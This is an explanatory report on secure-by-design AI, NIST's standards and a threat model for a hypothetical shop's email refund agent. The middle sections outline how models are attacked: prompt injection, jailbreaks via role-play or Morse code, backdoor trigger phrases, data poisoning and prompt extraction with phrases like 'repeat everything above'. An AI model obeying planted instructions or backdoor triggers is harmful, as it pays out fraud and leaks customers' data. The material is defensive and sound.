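# Secure-by-design AI and NIST's role in setting security standards

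## What secure by design means and what NIST does

Secure by design means that the maker of a technology product treats security as a core requirement from the earliest planning and takes responsibility for its customers' security. Government cybersecurity agencies first urged makers of ordinary software to adopt this approach, and in 2023 they extended it to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the detailed guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards and guidelines but does not regulate companies.

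### The problem and the three principles

Customers usually bear the consequences of security flaws that companies create. A company that ships early gets the sales, but when an intruder later exploits a flaw in the product, the customers have to install the fix, clean up the breach and explain to people where their data went. Customers are also badly placed to protect themselves. The *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), say that AI users typically lack the visibility or expertise to understand the risks in the systems they use, let alone fix them.

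In 2023 CISA, the NCSC and partner agencies in other countries published three principles for makers. The first is to take ownership of customers' security outcomes. A maker should remove the risks it can, and tell people further down the supply chain what risks remain and how to use the product safely. The second is "radical transparency and accountability", which means being open about flaws, including embarrassing ones. The third is to organise the company so that security is a top business priority. This requires leadership because security competes with release dates for money and staff, and a mid-level engineer cannot decide which gets priority.

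Secure by default is narrower than secure by design, though people often confuse the two. A product is secure by default if it comes with its safest settings already on, at no extra charge. Ideally, CISA and NCSC would like the safest setting to be the only one, but where customers need a choice, they want the default to protect against common threats. They also want manufacturers to give customers good audit logs (records of who did what in the system) for free. A product can meet all these criteria and still be badly built, and safe settings do little to protect customers if the code has many vulnerabilities.

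### Evidence from Android

The clearest measured case for fixing flaws at the source comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Most of Android's security flaws used to be memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. An attacker can exploit these flaws to take control. The older programming languages C and C++ largely leave it to programmers to avoid them. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could cause them. (A compiler is the program that turns source code into something a machine can run.)

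Google concentrated on new code instead of rewriting its existing code. This works because people find and fix the flaws in old code over time, so a disproportionate share of the remaining flaws are in recent code. Google reported 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the blog of ThreatDown, a security company. By 2024 there were fewer than 50, according to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site. Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24% over six years, and in November 2025 Google's Jeff Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that it had dropped below 20% for the first time. The falling counts are better evidence than the falling share, because the share can also fall when other kinds of flaw multiply.

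Vander Stoep also compared how densely flaws occur in each language. About 5 million lines of Rust in Android had produced one potential memory-safety flaw, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million. One flaw is too little data for a reliable estimate, and the Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if the true Rust rate were fifty times higher, it would be a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

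The one flaw was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of the space set aside for some data) in CrabbyAVIF, an image-handling component. Google caught it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, the software that hands out memory to programs, provided a second layer of defence behind the language. It surrounds large blocks of memory with guard areas that turn an overflow into a crash, which would have made the flaw unexploitable even if it had shipped. Google still gave the flaw a public identifier and published a post-mortem, which is roughly what the transparency principle calls for.

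Google's data suggest that improving security saved time, which is surprising because security usually requires some sacrifice. For medium and large changes, engineers rolled back Rust code about a quarter as often as C++ code, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. These are Google's figures about its own engineers, but the Rust and C++ groups overlapped heavily, which makes the comparison fairer than most of its kind.

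Android still has flaws. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes the fixes from a single month. The most severe flaw let an attacker run code remotely without the user doing anything. Google reduced one very dangerous class of flaw, but the other classes need different fixes.

### AI as software

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023), CISA officials Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring argued that AI makers owe their customers everything that other software makers owe theirs. They described AI as "software that does fancy data processing". It may be very powerful, but it has designers, suppliers, bugs and an end of life like any other software, and the established practices for each of these apply.

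Lai and Spring thought programs that open AI model files should be written in memory-safe languages and should guard against hostile code hidden in the files. Flaws in AI systems should get CVE identifiers, the public numbers used to track vulnerabilities. A product's software bill of materials, which lists its components, should include models and the data behind them. Lai and Spring thought AI engineers had skipped much of this and were piling up technical debt, the future work created by today's shortcuts, and they called AI the "high interest credit card" of such debt.

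They acknowledged that some problems are specific to AI, such as an attacker altering an image so that a car's vision system misreads it, and that ordinary input checks do little to prevent them. But they argued that these problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker can also change a model's output by breaking into the computer that runs it.

Putting conventional security ahead of AI-specific problems made good sense for a program that classifies images. It is less convincing for an AI agent, a model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending email or running code. An attacker who plants hostile instructions in a message the agent will read may not need a conventional break-in. The basic claim still holds, because the maker remains the party best placed to limit what the agent can do.

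It helps here to take an AI system apart. Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that answers customers and can issue refunds. It has five kinds of part:

- **Data:** the material the developer trained the model on, plus the order records it looks up.
- **Model weights:** the numbers learned in training. Whoever has a copy of them can run the model.
- **Software:** the ordinary code that loads the weights, serves the chat window and keeps the logs.
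- **Instructions:** the shop's standing text on how the assistant should behave, and whatever customers type.
- **Tools:** the connections through which the assistant reads an order or pays out a refund.

Security specialists judge how well each part is protected by three goals, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to see something can see it, so a thief who copies the weights violates it. Integrity means that nobody can tamper with the system or its data, so that the system does what its owner intended. Someone can attack integrity by planting material in the training data to change how the model behaves (data poisoning), and a customer can attack it by writing a message that gets the assistant to give an undeserved refund (prompt injection). Availability means that the system works when people need it, so a flood of junk requests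 that takes the assistant offline violates it.

### The joint guidelines of November 2023

In November 2023, CISA and NCSC turned the general argument into practical guidelines. CISA announced that 23 cybersecurity organisations had signed them. The guidelines cover all types of AI system, not only the most advanced models, and closely follow existing software guidance, including NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. The agencies divided the work into four stages.

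At the design stage, the provider writes a threat model, which describes what an attacker could target and what harm would follow. It should also check that the task needs AI. If it uses an outside model, it should treat the file as untrusted code, scan it and run it in isolation. If the AI can trigger actions, such as changing files, the provider restricts which actions are possible. Throughout, the provider applies least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Users should have to opt in to the riskier capabilities.

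During development, the provider holds its suppliers to the standards it applies to its other software and tracks where its models, data, prompts and logs are. It records where training data came from, along with cryptographic hashes, short codes that show whether a file has been altered. It also needs to be able to restore a known good version after an attack. The agencies expected high technical debt in AI because development cycles are fast and there are few settled protocols.

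When deploying a model, the provider controls access to it to guard against attackers copying its weights or sending enough queries to reconstruct what it does. The provider also assumes that incidents will happen and prepares for them. It releases a system only after security evaluation, such as red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and it tells users about known limitations.

The final stage, operation and maintenance, covers logging, monitoring, updates and sharing information with others, because a system that was safe at launch does not stay safe on its own.

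The guidelines are best at assigning responsibility for security. A shop's AI assistant may run on one company's model, through another's cloud service, with a third's software in between, and each company can blame the others for a security failure. CISA and NCSC say the provider of each component should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. The guidelines are recommendations that the two agencies had no means of enforcing, though the British government later based a code of practice on them.

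Both 2023 texts are dated because agents have changed the systems they describe, but CISA still listed both among its key AI publications in October 2025, when it last set out its AI work. It also described AI security as "starting with being secure by design". The list included newer guidance on deploying AI systems that others have built, an article on red teaming, and a playbook for companies that want to share information about AI threats with the agency. For AI, the programme at that point offered advice and a channel for voluntary cooperation.

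### What NIST is and what it publishes

CISA's principles set goals for makers, but an engineer deciding which access rules to put on a model needs more detailed guidance, which NIST provides. NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and works mainly on measurement. It calibrates instruments, provides official time and runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), NIST's job in AI is to develop voluntary standards, guidelines and risk-management frameworks together with the people who will use them.

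NIST documents are voluntary in that NIST itself cannot require companies to follow them, but a statute, purchasing contract or export rule can.

NIST publishes several types of documents, and confusing them leads to mistakes, such as treating a list of attacks as a list of requirements.

| Type | What it contains | Use for the shop's assistant | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Results an organisation should achieve, with the means left open | Deciding who answers for the assistant's risks and how to review them | AI Risk Management Framework |
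| Profile | A version of a framework that sets priorities for one sector or technology | Seeing which of those results matter most in retail | Planned profile on AI in critical infrastructure |
| Control catalogue | A long general list of specific security measures, or controls | Looking up ways to limit who may change the model | Special Publication 800-53 |
| Overlay | A selection of controls from a catalogue, adapted to one kind of system | Starting from a list someone has already fitted to AI agents | Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems |
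| Taxonomy | Agreed names and categories, with no requirements | Describing an attack so that outsiders understand which kind it was | NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning |

Frameworks and catalogues are both general. A profile makes a framework more specific, and an overlay does the same for a catalogue. A company could follow a framework faithfully and still choose poor controls, because the framework leaves that choice to the company.

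### Why the names changed in 2026

Anyone looking for these documents will now find two terms for the technology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are to write "super intelligence", or "SI", in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The White House added that the old name implied tools that merely copy human thinking.

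In the order, the new term covers whatever federal law already defines as AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The definition doesn't depend on how capable a system is, so a spam filter can qualify. Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the wording more aspirational than accurate. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition to Congress, so the scope could still change.

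Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and technical documents keep their old wording. The State Department's instructions also preserved legal language and historical records, but extended the new term to emails, speeches and official titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

The order has left NIST with a mix of old and new names. The day after the order, the agency updated its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its new heading. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft of that framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0.

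Having two terms is mostly a nuisance for companies, but it could become worse. In *AI by any other name?*, the attorney Jennifer Dickey advises them to plan for terms that may cover the same systems in some settings and not in others. Wiley sees a risk that federal language will drift from international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes, all of which use the term "AI". A vendor that promised in 2025 to follow the AI framework might reasonably be unsure whether that promise applies to the SI framework.

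### How NIST drafts, and the centre that tests models

NIST develops its guidance in public. It may publish a concept note first, as it did for the critical-infrastructure profile, before issuing a full draft and inviting comments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure how much an AI model helps a person do something beyond their own ability, shows the usual pace. NIST released the initial public draft on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February, so 90 days will pass before revision can properly start. Consultation lets companies point out what would not work in practice and makes them more likely to adopt a voluntary document. It also means that the guidance trails the technology, and the most relevant NIST text will often still be a draft.

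The uplift draft comes from a small centre inside NIST that tests advanced AI models and works with their developers. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such collaboration. Under a research agreement announced in February 2025, the company Scale AI built a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and Scale contributed its expertise in building tests. Scale then tested about 30 leading models on the questions and found that they usually answered even questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

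CAISSI's position is shaky. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. One director was hired in April and lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. It still publishes on testing methods, as the uplift draft shows, but customers need the test results to know whether a given model passed.

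Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House now has CAISSI's staff reporting informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that findings unwelcome to the industry could be softened or withheld. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and both could be right. The arrangement changes little for a company choosing its protections, because the company can judge a published NIST guideline on its merits. It matters more for test results, which outsiders mostly have to take on trust.

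## Working out how an AI system can be attacked

CISA and NCSC ask for a threat model at the design stage, covering what an attacker could target and what harm would follow. A useful threat model also identifies who would want to attack the system and how they would get in. Writing one comes before choosing protections, because a company that has not worked out how it could lose money or data will choose protections based on what its vendors sell.

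In a more detailed version of the earlier example, the online shop's assistant is an agent that reads the shop's incoming email. For each message, the shop's software combines the shop's standing instructions, the message and the sender's order record into one text, and sends it to a model that another company built and runs. The model's answer can make the software look up any order, send an email, or refund an order to the card used to pay for it. No employee approves the refunds. A careful shop would not launch this, but starting with no protections makes it easier to see what each protection is for.

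The shop first lists what it has to lose (its assets), then every way that text, files or commands can get into the system (its entry points). Next it asks who might use each entry point and what the worst result would be, and ranks the threats by urgency. Most of this is the same for any software. The unfamiliar part is knowing which attacks on AI are possible, and NIST publishes a taxonomy of them.

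### How NIST sorts attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

NIST's "Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations" divides AI systems into predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A shop that uses a generative AI agent to handle emailed refund requests may also have a predictive spam filter screening the agent's mailbox, so it has to consider attacks on both.

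An attack happens during either training or deployment. With generative AI, different companies often collect the data, train the model and build the product, so someone could have tampered with a shop's model long before the shop signed a contract for it.

An attacker may have the familiar goal of breaking a system's availability, integrity or confidentiality, though researchers in this field usually call the last one privacy. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker wants to get past the owner's limits on what the system will produce.

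Capabilities are what an attacker can access or control, and they are probably the most useful part of the scheme for a small company. An attacker might control some of the training data, the model itself or the source code. Many attackers have only query access, meaning they can send the system inputs and see the outputs. An attacker has "resource control" if they can change a document, web page or other material that the model will read while it works. The shop's customers can't access the model's weights, but anyone with an email address can send the agent text to read.

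An attacker's knowledge of an AI system ranges from everything, in a white-box attack, to almost nothing, in a black-box attack. Keeping a model's details secret does not fully protect it, because attackers can develop some attacks on models with public weights and then use them on closed models. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how well a defence holds up in the worst case.

### The main classes of attack

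In an **evasion** attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs, and a spammer does much the same by rewording a message until it gets through a spam filter. The academic versions involve a lot of mathematics, which real attackers often do without. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, some of them by people wearing masks.

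**Poisoning** happens earlier, while the model is still learning. Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. In 2008, researchers showed that they could make a spam filter block legitimate email by training it on spam filled with words from legitimate email. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on only a few chosen inputs. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears. If the shop's supplier trained the model further on old customer emails, a fraudster could try to teach it to grant a refund whenever it sees a certain phrase. General degradation usually lowers measured accuracy enough to notice, but a good backdoor does not.

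**Privacy attacks** extract information that the system's owner meant to keep private. An attacker may try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is damaging if the data came from patients at an HIV clinic, for example. Language models also memorise some of their training text, and an attacker who supplies the start of a passage can sometimes get the rest, including phone numbers and email addresses. In model extraction, the attacker tries to learn a model's weights or design by sending it queries. Simple methods are often enough. With some models and datasets, a small set of fixed requests such as "repeat everything above" recovered more than 60% of the hidden instructions. The shop should assume that customers will eventually read its agent's standing instructions, and keep passwords out of them.

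In a **misuse** attack, the attacker is a user who wants something the owner forbids. The usual method is a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions. Some jailbreaks create a conflict between parts of the model's training, for example by telling it to play a character who never refuses. Others put the request in a form the model can process but its safety training did not cover, such as Morse code or a less common language. A stranger could jailbreak the refund agent to get help with malware, at the shop's expense.

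**Prompt injection** works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. A shop's rules and a customer's email arrive as one text, and nothing in the model's design reliably separates the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

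Prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the system's own user, and indirect when the attacker plants instructions in something the system will read later. The victim of an indirect attack is often the user. A model built into an email program might read a hostile message and forward private emails to the attacker. It might also send the hostile message to everyone in the address book, which would make the message a worm. An attack on the refund agent falls somewhere between the two types, because the agent treats the person writing to it as a customer to be served, but to the shop that person is a stranger sending in data. Many of the same defences apply to both types, so the shop doesn't need to decide which one it faces.

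A **supply-chain** attack reaches the buyer through a component that someone else made. The term overlaps with poisoning, which describes what the attacker did rather than how it reached the victim. An attacker can publish a free model with a backdoor in it and wait for companies to build on it. Large training datasets are often lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change their content. Researchers have also built models that look harmless at full precision but become harmful when someone compresses them to run on cheaper hardware.

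### The limits of known defences

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that few of these attacks can be reliably stopped. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Developers therefore adopt defences because they appear to work, and may learn from the next attack that they don't. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another team got around thirteen published defences. Often the inventors had tested a defence only against existing attacks, not against someone who knew about the defence and was trying to beat it.

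The more durable defences have drawbacks. Adversarial training, which trains a model on hostile inputs paired with the right answers, tends to make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Formal verification can prove that small changes to an input will not alter the answer, but it does not yet scale to large models. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single training record, protects the data but does not stop someone from extracting the model.

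Security also has theoretical limits. According to one result, if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompts will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. However, those prompts may be hard to find. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend adversarial testing for roughly this reason, since it can close many routes and make an attack require more resources than most attackers will spend. When an earlier edition of their report came out in January 2024, SecurityWeek quoted Vassilev as saying that anyone who denied the unsolved theoretical problems was "selling snake oil". NIST (2026) later announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security.

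The shop can't buy an AI model that never follows hostile instructions, so it can't drop prompt injection from its threat model. It has to assume that the AI model will sometimes do what an attacker wants, and use the threat model to work out how much harm the rest of the system would then allow. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing applications on that assumption.

### What the 2026 draft adds

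The 2025 edition, numbered AI 100-2 E2025, is the current final version. It replaced the January 2024 edition, and NIST said it had updated and restructured the material on generative AI. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), numbered SP 2400-102 E2026. Five of the six people who wrote the 2025 edition wrote the draft. The comment period closes on 18 December.

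NIST (2026) describes the new draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and the corresponding defences, and has given it a separate index of such attacks. The 2025 version had a two-paragraph section on agents, in which Vassilev and colleagues described security research on them as "still in its early stages". The new draft also uses "SI" in place of "AI".

The two paragraphs from 2025 already contained the case for this change. An agent has the weaknesses of the model inside it, but it also has tools. An attacker who hijacks one may therefore be able to run code or steal data, whereas injecting a prompt into a chatbot produces a bad answer. The older edition covers prompt injection at length, but mostly its effect on a model and its output. A company with an agent also needs to know what can go wrong when the agent acts on that output.

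The draft classifies attacks as the 2025 edition does, by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model based on the 2025 edition should therefore need additions rather than replacement. Until NIST finishes the new edition, it makes sense to take definitions from the 2025 edition and read the draft for its material on agents.

The taxonomy also gives each class of attack a reference number, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. If the shop uses these numbers in its threat model, an outside tester will know exactly which attack it means. The shop should also note the edition, because drafts change and NIST has reported an error in the index, on page x of Vassilev and colleagues.

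### A threat model for the refund agent

The table sets out the main threats to the refund agent, with the most urgent first.

| Rank and threat | Asset | Entry point | Likely attacker | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection to get refunds | The shop's money | Emails and attachments | Dishonest customers, organised fraudsters | The agent pays out thousands of undeserved refunds before anyone notices |
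| 2. Prompt injection to get data | Customers' names, addresses and orders | Emails and attachments | Data thieves, stalkers | The agent emails other people's records to a stranger |
| 3. Ordinary break-in | Passwords and keys for the payment and order systems | Staff accounts, servers, the shop's own code | Criminals | The intruder issues refunds and copies records without going through the agent |
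| 4. Tampered model or add-on | The agent's behaviour | The model supplier, its data, third-party software | A skilled group, or an insider at a supplier | A secret phrase makes the agent obey whoever knows it |
| 5. Overload | The service and the shop's bill for using the model | Floods of email, or messages that set off long tasks | Vandals, extortionists | Customers get no replies while costs climb |
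| 6. Extraction of instructions | The shop's refund rules | Emails | Curious customers, fraudsters | The rules become public and fraud gets easier |

The ranking is based on how easy an attack is and how much harm it would do. NIST offers no formula for weighing the two. Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much risk is acceptable because that depends too much on the situation. Another organization could therefore reasonably rank these threats differently.

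Using prompt injection to get refunds comes first because it is profitable and takes no more skill than writing an email. Refunds go only to the card used for the order, so a thief can't send the money to an arbitrary account. But a customer could still keep a television and get the price back, or tell a few thousand people online which wording worked.

The second threat, the leak of customer data, uses the same entry point as the refund threat and could easily rank above it. The shop can sometimes recover lost money, but it cannot make a customer's leaked address private again. For a pharmacy, the leak should rank higher because order records reveal customers' illnesses.

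An ordinary break-in could do more damage than either of the first two threats and ranks third only because it usually takes more work. Tampering with the model takes even more, since the attacker would have to compromise a supplier, or get a poisoned component past it, to steal from a single shop. The evidence from ID.me and the phishing detector suggests that attackers prefer simple methods when those work. Tampering is therefore unlikely, but it stays on the list because someone who wanted to attack all of the supplier's customers at once might find the effort worthwhile, and the shop would have little chance of spotting the backdoor in advance.

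These ranks apply only to this design. Requiring an employee to approve every refund over £50 would reduce the first threat but not change the second. The shop should redo the table whenever it gives the agent a new tool or a new source of text, because either can introduce a new threat.

### How threat models go wrong

People often consider attacks on the AI model but forget the system around it. Using NIST's taxonomy as a checklist encourages this mistake. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out conventional cyberattacks, such as attacks on the platform that runs the AI, because other taxonomies cover them. A shop that worked only from their list would miss the third row of its own table, where an intruder with a stolen payment key can attack without talking to the agent. They also cite studies of real vulnerabilities suggesting that security works best when it covers data, models,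 software, networks and storage together.

Companies also tend to trust the model supplier, although Vassilev and colleagues advise treating models as untrusted components. The shop has a contract with a well-known firm, so it marks the model as safe in its diagram and doesn't consider what happens if the model misbehaves. But even an honest supplier can pass on a problem it doesn't know about. A buyer who has the weights cannot inspect them for hidden flaws as a programmer might inspect open-source code, and researchers have found backdoors that survive both further training by the buyer and additional safety training. The shop can include "the model does what an attacker wants" as an event in its threat model, then trace what the refund tool and the order database would let the model do.

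Overlooking text from strangers is the omission most likely to hurt the refund agent. People remember the body of the email more often than the attachment, the quoted message further down, or the delivery note that a customer typed into a form and that is now stored in the order record. The delivery note is easy to miss because it comes from the shop's own database, which looks like a trusted source. Attackers can also hide instructions in parts of a document that people do not see, encode them, or use a short message that sends the model to a web page containing the rest.

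A simple way to find the entry points is to print everything the model receives for one real email and mark who wrote each part. Any part that someone outside the shop could have written is an entry point, even if it passed through three of the shop's own systems first.

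## Choosing security measures with NIST's frameworks and controls

The online shop now has a ranked list of threats to its refund agent and must decide what to do about them. NIST offers guidance at three levels of detail. The AI Risk Management Framework sets general aims for any organisation that makes or uses AI. The draft Cyber AI Profile ranks cybersecurity outcomes by how urgent they are for AI. Special Publication (SP) 800-53 catalogues specific measures, and NIST is writing overlays that adapt it to AI. The overlays would help an engineer most but are the least finished.

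### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as a way to manage risks to "individuals, organizations, and society", which covers far more than security. If the refund agent turned down more requests from customers who write poor English, the shop would have a risk to manage under the framework, even without an attack.

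The framework lists seven qualities of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair. These qualities can conflict. For example, keeping every customer email for years would help the shop investigate an attack but give a thief more personal data to steal. NIST leaves each organisation to settle such conflicts.

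The framework divides the work into four functions. NIST applies the first, govern, to everything an organisation does about AI risk, while an organisation can apply the other three to one system at one stage of its life. The shop might use them like this:

- **Govern:** the owner decides who answers for the agent and who may switch it off.
- **Map:** staff write down what the agent does, whom it affects and what could go wrong. The threat model belongs here.
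- **Measure:** testers find out how often a hostile email gets an undeserved refund.
- **Manage:** the shop acts on the results, perhaps by capping refunds, or by deciding that the agent isn't worth the risk.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which describes the risks that generative AI creates or worsens and suggests actions to address them. Information security is one of its twelve risk groups. Others include confidently stated falsehoods and leaks of personal data. The profile is a good way to check that a threat model covers risks other than attackers.

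The framework doesn't choose a company's security controls for it. For cybersecurity, it refers readers to NIST's other publications, including the Cybersecurity Framework.

The illustration that NIST published with the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, now open for comment, shows the same four functions, so a company that has organised its work around them probably won't have to start again. Some of the revision has a political origin. According to a note added to the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction gives NIST no reason to change the framework's security content, though NIST may have had other reasons to do so. Version 1.0 remains the finished text, and a company that relies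 on it should compare the two versions' passages on security and resilience before the comment period ends, while an objection is most likely to have an effect.

### What the Cyber AI Profile adds

The Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0, is NIST's general guide to managing cybersecurity. It has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. SiliconANGLE's *NIST releases draft AI cybersecurity framework profile to guide secure AI adoption* (2025) describes them as a common language for security staff in different industries. Both frameworks have a function called govern, but in the Cybersecurity Framework it covers only cybersecurity.

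The six functions contain 106 outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through all of them and notes what AI changes about each. It assumes that the reader already has a cybersecurity programme. Where AI changes nothing, it states that standard practices apply, so a security team can see which outcomes need no extra work for AI. The draft leaves AI undefined by design, so it covers search engines and older expert systems as well as language models. It applies to both the shop's spam filter and the refund agent.

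Megas and colleagues sort the advice into three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, along with their data and suppliers. "Defend" covers using AI for the organisation's own security, for example to pick out the real threats from thousands of alerts. "Thwart" covers countering attackers who use AI, who might fake a voice, generate malware that existing scanners miss, or set an agent to work through several stages of a break-in. A shop that uses no AI would still need the advice on thwarting attacks, since a criminal could use AI to imitate the owner's voice and ask an employee for the payment password.

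Each outcome has a priority in each area: 1 is high, to be addressed first with the resources available; 2 is moderate, to be addressed next; and 3 is foundational, which Megas and colleagues stress does not mean low. The priorities do not reflect how hard an outcome is to achieve.

Outcome GV.OC-05 has a different priority in each area. An organisation achieves it by understanding which services it depends on and telling the right people. Megas and colleagues note that AI output is unpredictable, so they want guardrails and a backup plan for every kind of use.

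| Focus area | Priority | What Megas and colleagues suggest | What it could mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | Identify the business results that rely on AI and tell the teams concerned. Make sure users can recognise a mistake and know what to do about it | Staff know that refunds depend on another company's model, and can pay them by hand if it fails |
| Defend | 2 | Identify which defences rely on AI. Protect them with human checks and with thresholds for when an output is reliable enough to act on | An employee looks at messages the spam filter is unsure about |
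| Thwart | 3 | Standard practices apply | The shop keeps its existing list of critical suppliers up to date |

The differences make sense because a shop can't plan for a model's failure if it doesn't realise its refunds depend on that model. An attacker's use of AI, by contrast, hardly changes what the shop depends on.

Other rankings are easier to dispute. Megas and colleagues give the outcome on legal and contractual requirements a 1 under Defend and a 3 under Secure. They explain that AI can help with compliance work and that defensive tools handle sensitive logs. But they also describe the law on AI as changing rapidly, and a hospital about to put an AI system in front of patients might reasonably give that outcome a 1 under Secure too. Megas and colleagues call their ranking "a subjective exercise" and expect organisations to move outcomes up or down. The ranking is based on literature,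 expert opinion and a series of public meetings in 2025, not on a count of which failures have cost organisations the most.

The profile also connects the broad outcomes to specific measures. For GV.OC-05, Megas and colleagues list five controls from SP 800-53, including SA-09, which covers services that outside companies provide. A company can therefore start from an outcome it wants and find the measures NIST associates with it. The profile doesn't include similar links to the AI Risk Management Framework, because NIST was revising that framework and left them for a later version. A company using both has to match them up itself.

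The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, the earliest kind NIST publishes in full, and Megas and colleagues warned that it could change significantly. NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026, and the comment period ended on 30 January. An initial public draft was to follow. The preliminary draft is good enough for deciding what to work on first, but writing its priority numbers into a contract would be a mistake. Anyone using those numbers should check whether the next draft has changed them.

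### From a catalogue to an overlay

SP 800-53 makes the guidance specific enough to act on. It contains hundreds of controls, grouped into families such as access control (AC) and configuration management (CM). AC-06, for example, is least privilege. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which strengthens or extends a control. SC-07 covers protecting a system's boundary, and SC-07(10) adds measures to stop people from taking data out through it.

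The requirement in a control states what the organisation must do if it adopts the control. Some requirements contain blanks, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters, for details such as how often to carry out a check. The control's discussion explains it and gives examples but doesn't add requirements. This matters when NIST adapts a control for AI, because a company can ignore advice in the discussion and still meet the requirement.

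No organisation needs every control in the catalogue, so NIST selects starting sets, or baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems in a companion volume, SP 800-53B. A system has moderate impact if a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do serious, but not severe or catastrophic, harm to the organisation, its assets or people.

In 2025, NIST began a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It became COSIS in October 2026, following the executive order on terminology, according to the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project covers five use cases, which NIST describes in *COSAiS Use Cases*. The agency plans to publish them in four volumes, along with an overview, IR 8605.

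| Use case | What it covers | Planned volume |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Systems that forecast, classify or recommend, such as software that reviews job applications | IR 8605A |
| Adapting and using generative AI | Systems that create text, images or other content from a user's prompt | IR 8605B |
| Security controls for AI developers | Building models, with links from SP 800-53 to NIST's guidance on secure development and misuse | IR 8605C |
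| Using a single AI agent | A system that takes actions towards a goal with limited human supervision | IR 8605D |
| Using several AI agents | Agents that coordinate their actions | IR 8605D |

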